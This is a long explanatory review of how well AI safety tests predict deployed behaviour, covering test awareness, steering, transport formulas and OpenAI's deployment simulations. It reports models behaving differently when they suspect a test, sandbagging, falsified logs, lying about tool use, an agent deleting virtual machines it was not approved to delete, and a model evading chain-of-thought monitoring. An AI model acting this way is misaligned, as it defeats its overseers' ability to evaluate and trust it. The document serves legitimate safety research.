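For ordinary tasks, the models had great difficulty telling a simulated session from a real one. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, picked the simulated session 62 percent of the time. The comparison is imperfect because all the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated sessions of its own. With the sabotage scenarios, the models could tell the difference, and they often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject in their reasoning. In those scenarios, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7 percent of cases without reasoning and 17.1 percent with it. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5 and 36.3 percent. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers had no access to its chain of thought.

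*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that open-weight models' awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario looked. Removing system prompt instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated this awareness even in capable models. A business's system prompt could therefore change how often a model suspects it is being tested.

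The distinction between task and environment matters because the two call for different remedies. Suspicion that comes from the environment follows S → C → B → Y, and the evaluators have to remove the cues or measure the belief. Suspicion that comes from the task follows

S → F → B → Y,

and conditioning on the task features blocks it without anyone having to measure B. Souly and colleagues make a similar point without a graph. If the tasks have the same distribution in test and deployment, suspicion about them will arise in deployment too, and the test remains representative. The transport formula loosens that condition. The tasks can occur at different rates, provided that the test includes every kind and reports a separate misbehaviour rate for each.

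This argument works only if a high-stakes task makes the model equally suspicious of a test in both settings. In deployment, such a task might come with evidence that the stakes are real, which a safe test can't supply. The cues then differ between settings even for the same task, so conditioning on the task is not enough.

The simulated user creates another difficulty because it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again, and often does so after the model has refused or remarked on a test. An analyst who keeps only the final version of each conversation is therefore conditioning on stated awareness, which is a descendant of the collider B. As a result, the remaining conversations overrepresent tasks that don't look suspicious. Souly and colleagues separately report results for the final version, any version and the average over versions. Human reviewers found no sabotage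 by any of the four models, and judged that the cases an automated grader had flagged were false alarms. The researchers add that a model might sabotage their work only when it was very confident that it wouldn't be caught.

### Changing the belief by experiment

Test runs in which a model recognises the test can't be reliably compared with runs in which it doesn't, because the tasks in the two groups are likely to differ. To isolate the effect of the model's belief that it is being tested, an experimenter has to change that belief and keep the task the same. This intervention is written do(b), where b is the belief.

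One method is to edit the chain of thought by adding or removing reasoning about being in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions changed when OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, describes the influence of stated awareness on misbehaviour in OpenAI's o3 model as causal. It also reports that stated awareness on alignment evaluations grew from 2 to 20.6 percent during a stretch of capabilities training that included no alignment tests.

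The same post shows why a count of such statements does not predict behaviour. It tracks a broader category, which OpenAI calls metagaming, of reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario's story. The rates below compare the end of that stretch of training with the released o3.

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately scoring low on a quiz | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
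| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Metagaming and misbehaviour rose together in one test and fell together in the other. Neither change isolates the effect of the belief, because further training altered the whole model, not just B. For the logs, OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing that reasoning down. A third test checks whether the model gives a safety board an altered copy of its earlier answers. In that test, reasoning about oversight increased during the capabilities training, but the rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change.

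A model's belief that it is being tested may also have no fixed effect, because the model still has to guess what the test rewards. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly recognises an alignment test but wrongly concludes that it should follow every instruction, including dangerous ones. Incentives can also make a model more likely to recognise a test. In the quiz, several measures of awareness rose over training when OpenAI told the model that it was in an evaluation and that a high score would block its deployment. They did not rise when a low score would block deployment instead. This difference supports the arrow from task features to B.

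Activation steering intervenes further inside the model by adding a vector to its activations as it runs. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research points to an experiment in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic steered against features that had become more prominent during alignment training, including one for fake or suspicious content. The model then said less often that it was being tested, and its misaligned behaviour increased, as one would expect if the belief that it was being tested had been suppressing that behaviour.

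If steering could switch the belief off in every test run and change nothing else, the developer would hardly need the transport formula for B. The test in the worked example would show 5 percent, close to the 4.9 percent in deployment, and the developer would only have to adjust for the mix of tasks. But a feature for fake content may have other effects, such as making the model wary of scams. Weakening the feature could then increase misbehaviour without changing what the model believes about tests.

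One way to check is to use a model whose test-only behaviour is known in advance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add type hints (optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds) in evaluations but not in deployment. Steering it towards deployment reduced the type hints. This is good evidence that steering can suppress a test-only habit, though a deliberately trained habit may be easier to suppress than one that arose by itself. The same paper cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which steering awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour by different amounts and in different directions across models.

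Steering can also damage the model. When Heidari and colleagues steered hard, Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some settings. At usable strengths, steering towards the evaluation side made models talk about tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering the other way did not consistently reduce such talk, since there was almost none to begin with. To avoid mistaking damage for an effect of the belief, experimenters can also steer along a random direction. Nayan and colleagues did this in two small Gemma models and found that the awareness direction shifted results on three tasks, while random directions did not.

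Developers could also try to train the model not to recognise tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, proves that, under certain assumptions, the amount of information a model's decision-making representations contain about the setting limits how much its behaviour can differ between evaluation and deployment. This generalises the first factor in the worked example. If B occurs equally often in both settings, it carries no information about the setting and produces no gap.

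Santos-Grueiro's training method penalises a model when a simple classifier can tell evaluation from deployment by looking at its activations. In controlled examples, it reduced sycophancy towards certain kinds of user, insecure code that appeared only after a trigger, and leaks of memorised data, with no measurable loss of usefulness. In the insecure-code example, however, the bad behaviour declined even though the classifier could still tell the two settings apart, and in some runs it disappeared and then came back as the penalty increased. Santos-Grueiro therefore presents the method as making test-dependent behaviour harder for a model, not impossible. Retraining also changes the model, so the results apply to deployment only if the developer releases the retrained version.

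*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists a remedy that acts earlier, limiting what models learn about evaluations during training. This would weaken the arrow from C to B, because a model that has never read about a benchmark can't recognise it by its format.

### Evidence that recognition often changes little

Several studies suggest that the second factor in the gap is small for many models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues that separates recognising a test from acting on that recognition, both conceptually and in the data. It also cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who checked 25 models for a compliance gap, which is a difference in how often a model complies with requests depending on whether it thinks its answers are being observed. Only five models had a gap above 1 percent. Knecht and colleagues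 (2026) inserted statements of awareness into the chains of thought of open-weight reasoning models and deleted existing ones. These edits had at most small effects on the answers.

If this holds for a given model, the developer can largely ignore evaluation awareness when computing the model's deployment rate. Suppose the coding agent misbehaved in 4.9 percent of the runs where it believed it was being tested and 5 percent of the runs where it didn't. Even if it recognized 60 percent of tests as tests, the test rate would be less than a tenth of a percentage point below the deployment rate.

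Knecht and colleagues edited the model's statements, but if its internal belief survives the deletion of a sentence about it, an unchanged answer is weak evidence about the belief's effect. This objection doesn't apply to studies that change what the model is told. In a draft report covering 32,170 runs, Jonnalagadda (2026) examines whether such framing affects behaviour through stated awareness. The wording of the prompt predicted changes in refusal more reliably than the model's statements did. The belief may affect refusals without being stated, or the wording may affect them without involving the belief.

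Nayan and colleagues tested 35 open models on 200 harmful requests with four added framings, which gave 140 comparisons with the plain request. Only 21 of the differences were statistically significant. The ones that did appear are hard to fit into a story in which models behave well because they recognise a test:

| Framing | Average compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| No framing | 18.0% |
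| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

Telling the models that the situation was real reduced compliance slightly more than telling them about a grader did. The paper argues that safety scores from tests tend to be too favourable, but in this experiment claiming that the situation was real made the models safer on average. The academic and hypothetical framings barely changed average compliance, although the hypothetical one raised it by 30.1 percentage points in one version of Qwen2. Mentioning a grader may also make a model more careful even without changing its beliefs, so these are effects of the cues and only partly of B.

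The results also depended on the grader. When keywords rather than a language model identified compliance, only one of the 140 differences was significant. Across the paper's experiments, measures of recognition, behaviour and steerability were mostly unrelated, with only one of 15 correlations significant. A model's high recognition score is therefore a poor guide to whether its test results need correcting.

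OpenAI and Anthropic found effects on misbehaviour in frontier models tested in elaborate scenarios, while many of the null results come from smaller open models, often on single questions. A developer cannot safely apply either group of results to a new frontier agent without measuring the effect in that agent. The developer also has to compare the size of the effect with the misbehaviour rate they want to predict. A gap of half a percentage point between test and deployment hardly matters if the agent misbehaves in 5 percent of sessions, but if it misbehaves in one test session in a thousand, the same gap would make the deployment rate six times the test rate.

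### Recognising deployment

A yes-or-no variable B can't distinguish a model that is unsure whether a situation is real from one that is confident it is. Some AI safety researchers argue that this confidence, which they call deployment awareness, is more dangerous than recognising tests.

A misaligned model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will visibly misbehave in the tests it fails to recognise. In the worked example, this happens in 40 percent of runs. But a model that waits for strong evidence of real power, as in the safe-to-dangerous argument, would pass every test without recognising any of them. Making tests more realistic by removing signs of testing doesn't solve this, because the model relies on signs in deployment that its situation is real.

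In the transport formula, this is a failure of overlap. Let B take three values: the model thinks it is in a test, is unsure, or is confident that it is in real use. If the model is never confident of real use during testing, the tests cannot measure how often it misbehaves in that state. Suppose the coding agent becomes confident of real use in 1 percent of deployed sessions. Even with a perfect test record, it could misbehave in anywhere from 0 to 10,000 of every million sessions.

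Steering might fill the empty group by making the model more confident during tests that it is deployed, as the researchers did with the model that writes type hints. But steering the model towards a general belief that "this is deployment" may not have the same effect as showing it a detailed situation that nobody could plausibly have faked.

The argument requires a lot of the model, which has to pursue some aim consistently, pass up the many real opportunities it is unsure about, and reach the same decision in separate sessions, often without remembering the others. Its proponents reply that the model might not need to reason this out, because training that punishes visible misbehaviour could favour models that are cautious whenever they are in doubt, much as weeding favours weeds that look like the crop.

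There is little evidence so far that models become confident they are not being tested. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 percent of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex traffic, and in about 0.03 percent of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the deployment environment. Models usually don't state deployment awareness clearly, according to one commenter on *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, a post by Santiago Aranguri of the interpretability company Goodfire. Kimi K2.5 occasionally calls a request genuine, but mostly after first raising a doubt. All of this evidence comes from what models write, which has proved a poor guide to whether they recognize tests. Anthropic's internal measure doesn't settle the matter either, because its grader looked for signs that the model thought it was in a test,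 not for signs that it was sure it wasn't.

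## How well have predictions from tests matched deployment?

No published study seems to have drawn a selection diagram for a frontier model's safety test, derived a transport formula from it and compared its prediction with what happened in deployment. Two searches of preprints in late 2026 found none, though one may exist under another name. Reynolds mentions selection diagrams and advises anyone making a causal claim about deployment to meet their requirements, but does not draw one. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reported no other known statistical framework that handled covariate shift, selection bias and complex model outputs together while using imperfect automated ratings.

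The two parts of such a study have been done separately. Researchers have applied selection diagrams to ordinary software, and OpenAI, without using a diagram, has compared forecasts of a model's misbehaviour with how the model behaved after release.

### Selection diagrams for ordinary software

Javidian, Jamshidi and Valtorta (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Performance Modeling of Configurable Systems*, asked whether the effect of a software setting on performance carries over when the hardware, workload or software version changes. They analysed 65 such changes in four programs: a logic solver, the database SQLite, the video encoder x264 and the machine-learning library XGBoost. They used algorithms to infer a causal graph for each environment from the measurements and some expert knowledge. Usually fewer than six settings affected a given performance measure.

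The researchers placed selection nodes only at the performance measures, so a typical diagram was

setting → performance ← S.

Conditioning can't block that arrow from S, but Javidian and colleagues still count these effects as transportable because an analyst can estimate them from observations in the target alone. Pearl and Bareinboim call this trivial transportability. Estimating them this way worked because conditioning on a setting gave the same result as intervening on it.

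Trivial transportability doesn't help with a release decision, because a new model has no deployment data before its release. The results also cover only what the graphs permit and don't include how close a transported number came to a measured one.

### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compares forecasts with outcomes. Users' conversations with an earlier model are each cut off after a user's message, and the candidate model writes the next reply. A grading model checks these replies for misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real conversations.

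The study does not describe its method in terms of transportability. In the reading suggested earlier, the conditioning variable H is the conversation up to the cut, and the forecast is

P*(y|do(m)) ≈ Σ_h P(y|do(m), h) P_old(h),

where P_old(h) is how often each conversation occurred with the earlier model. This is the transport formula with P_old(h) in place of P*(h). The candidate model supplies the first factor, and recent traffic, which should resemble the traffic after release, supplies the second.

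On this reading, the forecast is right if the new model responds to a given conversation in the simulation as it would in the product, and if it is given the same conversations as the old model was. The second condition can fail even if users bring the same requests, because a long conversation contains the model's own earlier replies. H is therefore partly a mediator, like session length in the coding-agent example. The new model continues from the old model's replies in the simulation but from its own in deployment.

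The researchers analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the rest concerned dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

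### What the forecasts got right

OpenAI compared the simulation with its "challenging prompts", which it uses in system cards and launch decisions. These prompts also come from real traffic, but OpenAI selected them because earlier models had misbehaved on them. They cover nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 changes across the three releases. The real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92 percent), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54 percent).

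The thirteen cases are a small sample, and they aren't independent because the same categories recur from release to release. Three of the challenging prompts' six failures were on extremism, where the prompts drew no unsafe answers from any model and so could not predict a change. Across all 27 changes, including the small ones, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times. Small changes are harder to predict, but they matter less to a release decision.

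The simulation predicts rates as well as the direction of change. Across 60 pairs of category and release, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

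The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and any method that gets such differences roughly right will have a high correlation. The published GPT-5.4 rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

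Simulated replies can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The researchers later found that an automated audit of simulated replies would have caught this before release. They call the evidence limited because it comes from one fairly common behaviour.

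### Where the forecasts failed

The team had registered the hypothesis that simulation would be more accurate than assuming that nothing changes from the previous model. It scored each forecast by the probability the forecast assigned to the observed number of incidents. The result did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

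These are five of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. The rate of calculator hacking also tripled, but the simulation predicted a large fall, and its forecast was 21 times too low. Its average accuracy was poor because of its errors on calculator hacking and fabricated facts. Without those two categories, it would have been more accurate than a forecast based on the previous model's rates. It would have been much further behind that forecast if it had not done so well on lying about tools.

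The researchers point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In those cases the old rate is hard to improve on as a prediction, and any bias in the simulation makes its prediction worse. The simulation beat the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. But a developer can't use this to choose between the two methods before a release, because it doesn't yet know which rates will change.

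The simulation also gave more accurate rates than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers say this result is not confirmatory because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes. The registered estimates for the challenging prompts contained a coding error, and fixing it made the prompts better predictors. The team had also entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the previous model's rates look like a worse forecast than they were. Both corrections weakened the case for OpenAI's own method. That makes the report easier to trust, but the evidence is weaker than the registered analysis suggested.

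### Errors from the environment and from the conversations

The two conditions in the transport reading correspond to two sources of error. The researchers' comparison of GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations and on its own, which measured the effect of the conversations, also gives the error from the environment. If the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations differs from the real rate, the simulated environment is at fault. The two errors multiply:

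forecast / actual = (rate on old conversations / rate on own conversations) × (rate on own conversations / actual).

The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21. The conversations account for a factor of 2.5 at most, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight. The two errors can also be in opposite directions and partly cancel, so an accurate forecast may be partly luck.

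The researchers suspect that most of the environment error came from generating replies with different software than ChatGPT uses to serve its users. They have since fixed this. Tools that rely on something outside the conversation, such as a web search, are harder to reproduce. A difference in how the browser works would affect every opportunity for calculator hacking in the same way, so sampling more conversations would not average it out. By contrast, the mix of conversations probably changes only gradually from one model to the next, which may be why it caused no errors of that size.

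In a selection diagram, the environment error follows the path S → E → Y, where E is the text and tool results that the environment gives the model. Conditioning on the conversation up to the cut doesn't block this path, so the developer has to make E behave the same way in both settings. OpenAI expects this to be easier than predicting how users' conversations will change.

Even a perfect simulator would have to predict a rate that changes over time. The weekly rate of misbehaviour often varied more within a single model's deployment than the average rate changed from one model to the next. System prompts and other parts of the product also changed in that time, so not all of the variation was due to users. Anyone forecasting a deployment rate therefore has to state which weeks the forecast covers.

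### Whether the simulation looks like a test

The researchers had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or evaluation to check how test-like the simulated conversations were. It labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9 to 100 percent for traditional tests, including coding and mathematics benchmarks. The model seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

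The model's reasoning showed a similar pattern, with metagaming (reasoning about grading and oversight) occurring in 0.12 percent of real conversations and in 62 to 76 percent of samples from alignment tests. On every measure of awareness, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

These results support the method, since they suggest that recognising a test adds little to the gap between simulation and deployment. But a new model might notice that the earlier replies in a conversation are not in its own style. This comparison could not have detected that, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations.

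### Simulated tools for coding agents

Simulating a coding agent is harder, because the agent's next step depends on what its last command did. Giving an untested agent access to live systems could cause the very damage that the developer wants to predict, and rebuilding every system that a session touched is often impossible. OpenAI's answer is to have a second language model make up the results of the agent's commands. UK AISI did the same in its sabotage tests, but OpenAI gave its simulator more to work with:

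- the commands and results from the original session;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can actually run commands;
- a database of commands and results from other sessions;
- read-only access to network services.

The researchers tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. A judging model saw the real end of a session next to a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time when the simulation had none of the extra resources and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 continued its own old sessions in this environment, it misbehaved at close to the real rates.

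The original session is less useful when the new model takes a different route from the old one. This is a problem for safety testing, because if the new model takes a new kind of destructive action, the original session contains no result to copy.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a later use of the method. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 in employees' coding sessions. OpenAI then saw increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored real internal use. In one case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. When the agent couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on them.

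This is the published evidence closest to the invented coding agent, and it is encouraging. But it wasn't purely a forecast, because some of the sessions the simulation started from came from employees already using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol. "Similar magnitude" is also too vague for an outsider to check.

For ChatGPT, OpenAI compares two simulations in the same system card. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both continue GPT-5.5's conversations, and OpenAI reports the relative change in rates between them. If the simulator halves both models' rates, the relative change stays the same. The method assumes that the simulator distorts both models' behaviour by the same factor, which is plausible for small updates but less so for a model that uses its tools in new ways.

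OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. GPT-5.4 is therefore the only release in these publications for which the team compared the outcomes with forecasts it had finalized before looking at them.

### Forecasts without private data

OpenAI tested WildChat as a substitute for private logs, using 100,000 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private traffic. Using WildChat, OpenAI correctly identified the better of two models 63.9 percent of the time, a little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

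Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought. When the grader had no access to it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models. It also has no records of agents working on real projects, and nobody has shown that a public collection could substitute for such records.

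### Rare failures, graders and self-testing

A simulation can only find failures common enough to appear in it, and OpenAI puts that limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. For the worst kinds of harm, developers still need tests that target dangerous situations.

The simulation also generates only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, adding more turns did not improve the forecasts much. But if a new model's problems develop gradually over many of its own replies, the simulation could miss them because it always starts from the old model's history. The main results apply only to the filtered ChatGPT traffic they came from.

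Another limit is that the study only shows that OpenAI can predict what its grader will flag. The same grader scored the simulated and real conversations, which keeps the two comparable. But if it misses half of all lies in both, the forecast will look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates are each half the true rate.

A grader can also detect bad behaviour more reliably in one model than in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks produced about 53 percent fewer serious flags for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI based the flags on the models' chains of thought, but found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there. In a causal graph, this would be an arrow from the model to the score that bypasses the model's behaviour. Weaker detection may therefore explain some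 of the drop, but probably not all of it, because Astra also did better in simulated workplaces where OpenAI counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases. These occurred in 3.4 percent of cases with Astra and 18.8 percent with Sol when neither model had instructions about when to ask for confirmation.

In every case, the company that developed the model also made the forecast. Anyone can read the registered GPT-5.4 predictions, but only OpenAI has the conversations needed to check them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised a related problem in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could become more worried if future models show much less misbehaviour, because they may have learned to evade the company's monitoring. It says that an outside evaluator can't rule this out with the usual pre-release tests, because that requires deep access to the developer's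 internal systems.

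## What can be said when a result cannot be transported?

An analyst who finds no transport formula may have missed one. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) shows that no formula exists by constructing two models that fit the same selection diagram. The models agree on everything researchers could measure (experiments in the test setting and ordinary records in both the test setting and deployment), but they disagree on the deployment quantity the researchers want. A transport formula computes its answer from those measurements, so it would give the same answer for both models and be wrong for at least one.

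### Two worlds with the same data

Their smallest example has an arrow X → Y, a hidden common cause of X and Y, and a selection node pointing at Y. Their equations fit an invented version of the coding agent, in which X is write access and Y is deletion. Half of all projects are old and half are new, but nobody records which. Users grant write access in every old project and never in a new one. In the sandbox, the agent deletes files only when the permission doesn't match the project's age, meaning that it has write access in a new project or lacks it in an old one. (It can delete without write access by running a project's own scripts.)

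Suppose the deployment logs show a deletion in every session. In world A, the agent's habit is reversed in deployment, so it deletes files only when the permission matches the project's age. In world B, it deletes files regardless of the permission.

| Deletion rate | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, users choose permissions | 0% | 0% |
| Sandbox, evaluators assign permissions at random | 50% | 50% |
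| Deployment logs | 100% | 100% |
| Deployment, write access for everybody | 50% | 100% |

The company can measure the first three rows but wants to know the fourth. The two worlds differ only in sessions where permission and age don't match, and users never create such sessions in deployment, so collecting more logs can't show which world is real. Jalaldoust and colleagues likewise note that a larger sample from the source cannot remove this kind of uncertainty.

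### What the complete algorithm decides

Bareinboim and Pearl's sID algorithm takes a selection diagram and a causal effect and decides whether the effect is transportable. It breaks the effect into factors and tries to derive each one from either the experiments in the test setting or observations in deployment. If it succeeds for every factor, it combines them into a transport formula. If it fails for one, it stops and returns the part of the diagram that caused the failure.

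That part always contains a structure called an *s-hedge*, made up of two clusters of variables, one inside the other. Hidden common causes connect the variables within each cluster, and a selection node points into both. Only the larger cluster includes the treatment, and both lead to the outcome through the same variables. In the example, the smaller cluster is just Y and the larger one is X and Y.

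Bareinboim and Pearl prove that every formula the algorithm returns is correct, and that it fails only when no formula exists. Their earlier procedure could miss transportable effects. In one of their diagrams, no selection node points at the outcome Y, but the effect still can't be transported because an s-hedge surrounds a variable further upstream. A developer who checks only the mechanism behind deletion could therefore miss the obstacle.

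A finding that a result cannot be transported applies only to the diagram and data the analyst supplied. Recording a hidden common cause or running another experiment can sometimes make a transport formula possible.

Even when the algorithm succeeds, its formula may require data on the new model that don't exist before the release, as with session length, because the algorithm assumes that the deployment records include cases with the treatment. Trivially transportable effects have the same problem, since an analyst estimates them from deployment records alone.

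### Bounds instead of a single number

Even when the data don't determine a rate, they may limit it. In the example with old and new projects, half the deployment sessions had write access, and the agent deleted files in all of those. Giving everybody write access can't change these sessions, so the deletion rate would be at least 50 percent. The agent could also delete files in all the other sessions, so the upper bound is 100 percent. Worlds A and B are the two ends of this range.

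Untested cases are simpler to bound. Suppose 10 percent of the coding agent's deployment sessions involve a live database, which the evaluators never included, and the other 90 percent have the deletion rate of 3.0 percent calculated earlier. The tested kinds contribute 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7 percentage points. The untested kind contributes between 0 and 10 points, so the overall rate lies between 2.7 and 12.7 percent. In general, if a share u of deployment is untested and the rest has rate r,

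(1 − u)r ≤ overall rate ≤ (1 − u)r + u.

This range has width u, and more tests of the kinds already run don't narrow it. The range may still be enough for a decision. A company that tolerates deletions in 15 percent of sessions can release the agent, while a company with a limit of 5 percent has to test the agent with live databases or keep it away from them.

An added assumption can narrow the range. If the agent deletes files in untested sessions no more often than in the worst tested stratum, where the rate was 30 percent, the upper bound falls to 2.7 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.7 percent. But the test data can't support this assumption, and it is least safe for a model that might be waiting until it has real power before doing harm.

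### Partial transportability

In larger diagrams, bounds are hard to find by hand. Jalaldoust and colleagues call the general problem *partial transportability*. The task is to find a limit that a quantity in the target domain cannot exceed in any model that fits the source data and the selection diagram.

The method sorts cases into types. If X and Y can each be only 0 or 1, then in any case, however complicated its hidden causes, Y responds to X in one of four ways: it is always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. Combining these four responses with the two possible values of X gives eight types. A model of this form, called a canonical model, needs only the probability of each type.

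A computer can then search over the possible probabilities in every domain. The probabilities for each source domain must reproduce that domain's data, and if the diagram shows that two domains share the mechanism behind a variable, that variable's types must be equally common in both. The highest value of the target quantity that meets these conditions is the upper bound. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that this bound is tight, meaning that no smaller upper bound would be valid for every model that fits the data and the diagram.

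A tight bound can still be nearly useless, as one of the paper's examples shows. A classifier predicts that Y is the opposite of X, and it is wrong about 10 percent of the time in one source domain and 6 percent in another. The target domain shares the mechanism for Y with the first source and the mechanism for X with the second. Solving the optimisation with the example's numbers gives a maximum error of about 96 percent in the target.

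The maximum is so high because in 72 percent of cases in the first source, X is 1 and Y is 0. The data are consistent with Y being 0 in all of these cases whatever X is. In the target, X is usually 0, so the classifier would usually predict 1 and be wrong in such cases. If the target combines the two mechanisms as the example defines them, the true error is only about 10 percent, but someone who sees only the source data and the diagram can't know this.

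Listing types soon becomes impossible, since an outcome with ten yes-or-no causes has 2^1024 of them. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues train neural networks to reproduce the source data while searching for the worst result in the target. If the search misses the true worst case, the bound will be too low, so this version is a weaker basis for a guarantee.

### Predicting what an agent will choose

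*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by three Google DeepMind researchers, derives its bounds on an agent's choices by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility under its internal causal model of the world. Observers can see the agent's decisions and their results but not the model.

The central assumption is *grounding*. An agent is grounded in a setting if its beliefs about the outcome of each decision there are correct. Training by trial and error might produce grounding. But agents with many different internal models can be grounded in the same setting and still choose differently elsewhere.

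An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new setting if observers can rule out at least one decision because, under every internal model that fits the observations, that decision is worse than some alternative. The agent is *strongly predictable* if they can rule out all decisions but one. Even weak predictability is useful for safety if the excluded decision is the dangerous one.

The paper's first theorem covers a new setting in which something fixes a variable Z at the value z. For each decision d, let p_d be how often Z already had that value in the observed setting, q_d how often it did so together with the context c that the agent now sees, and r_d the average utility in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. Observers can rule out a decision d′ if and only if some other decision d satisfies

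r_d q_d / (q_d + 1 − p_d) − (r_d′ q_d′ + 1 − p_d′) / (q_d′ + 1 − p_d′) > 0.

The first fraction is the lowest utility that the agent could expect from d, and the second is the highest it could expect from d′. In cases where Z had a value other than z, observers don't know what fixing it at z would do. The formula therefore uses the worst possible result for d in those cases and the best possible result for d′. If the first fraction is still larger than the second, the agent will not choose d′.

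The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It learned their effects in a group of patients, 40 percent of whom had blood pressure at the level Z = 1. Among the patients at that level, everyone given treatment 1 did well, and so did half of those given treatment 0. The AI will now treat people who take a second drug that fixes Z at 1, and it has no other information about them, so both denominators equal 1.

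Treatment 1 could help as few as 40 percent of the new patients, if it fails in everyone whose Z would otherwise have been different. Treatment 0 could help as many as 80 percent, which is the 20 percent seen to do well plus the 60 percent whose outcomes are unknown. Subtracting treatment 0's highest possible success rate from treatment 1's lowest gives 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. With the treatments swapped, the result is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Neither number is positive, so observers can't rule out either treatment. The paper gives two internal models that fit all the observations. An AI with one of them expects success rates of 80 percent for treatment 1 and 20 percent for treatment 0, while an AI with the other expects 40 and 80 percent.

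The condition is very demanding. If the decision doesn't affect Z, as in this example, p is the same for both decisions and the inequality simplifies to

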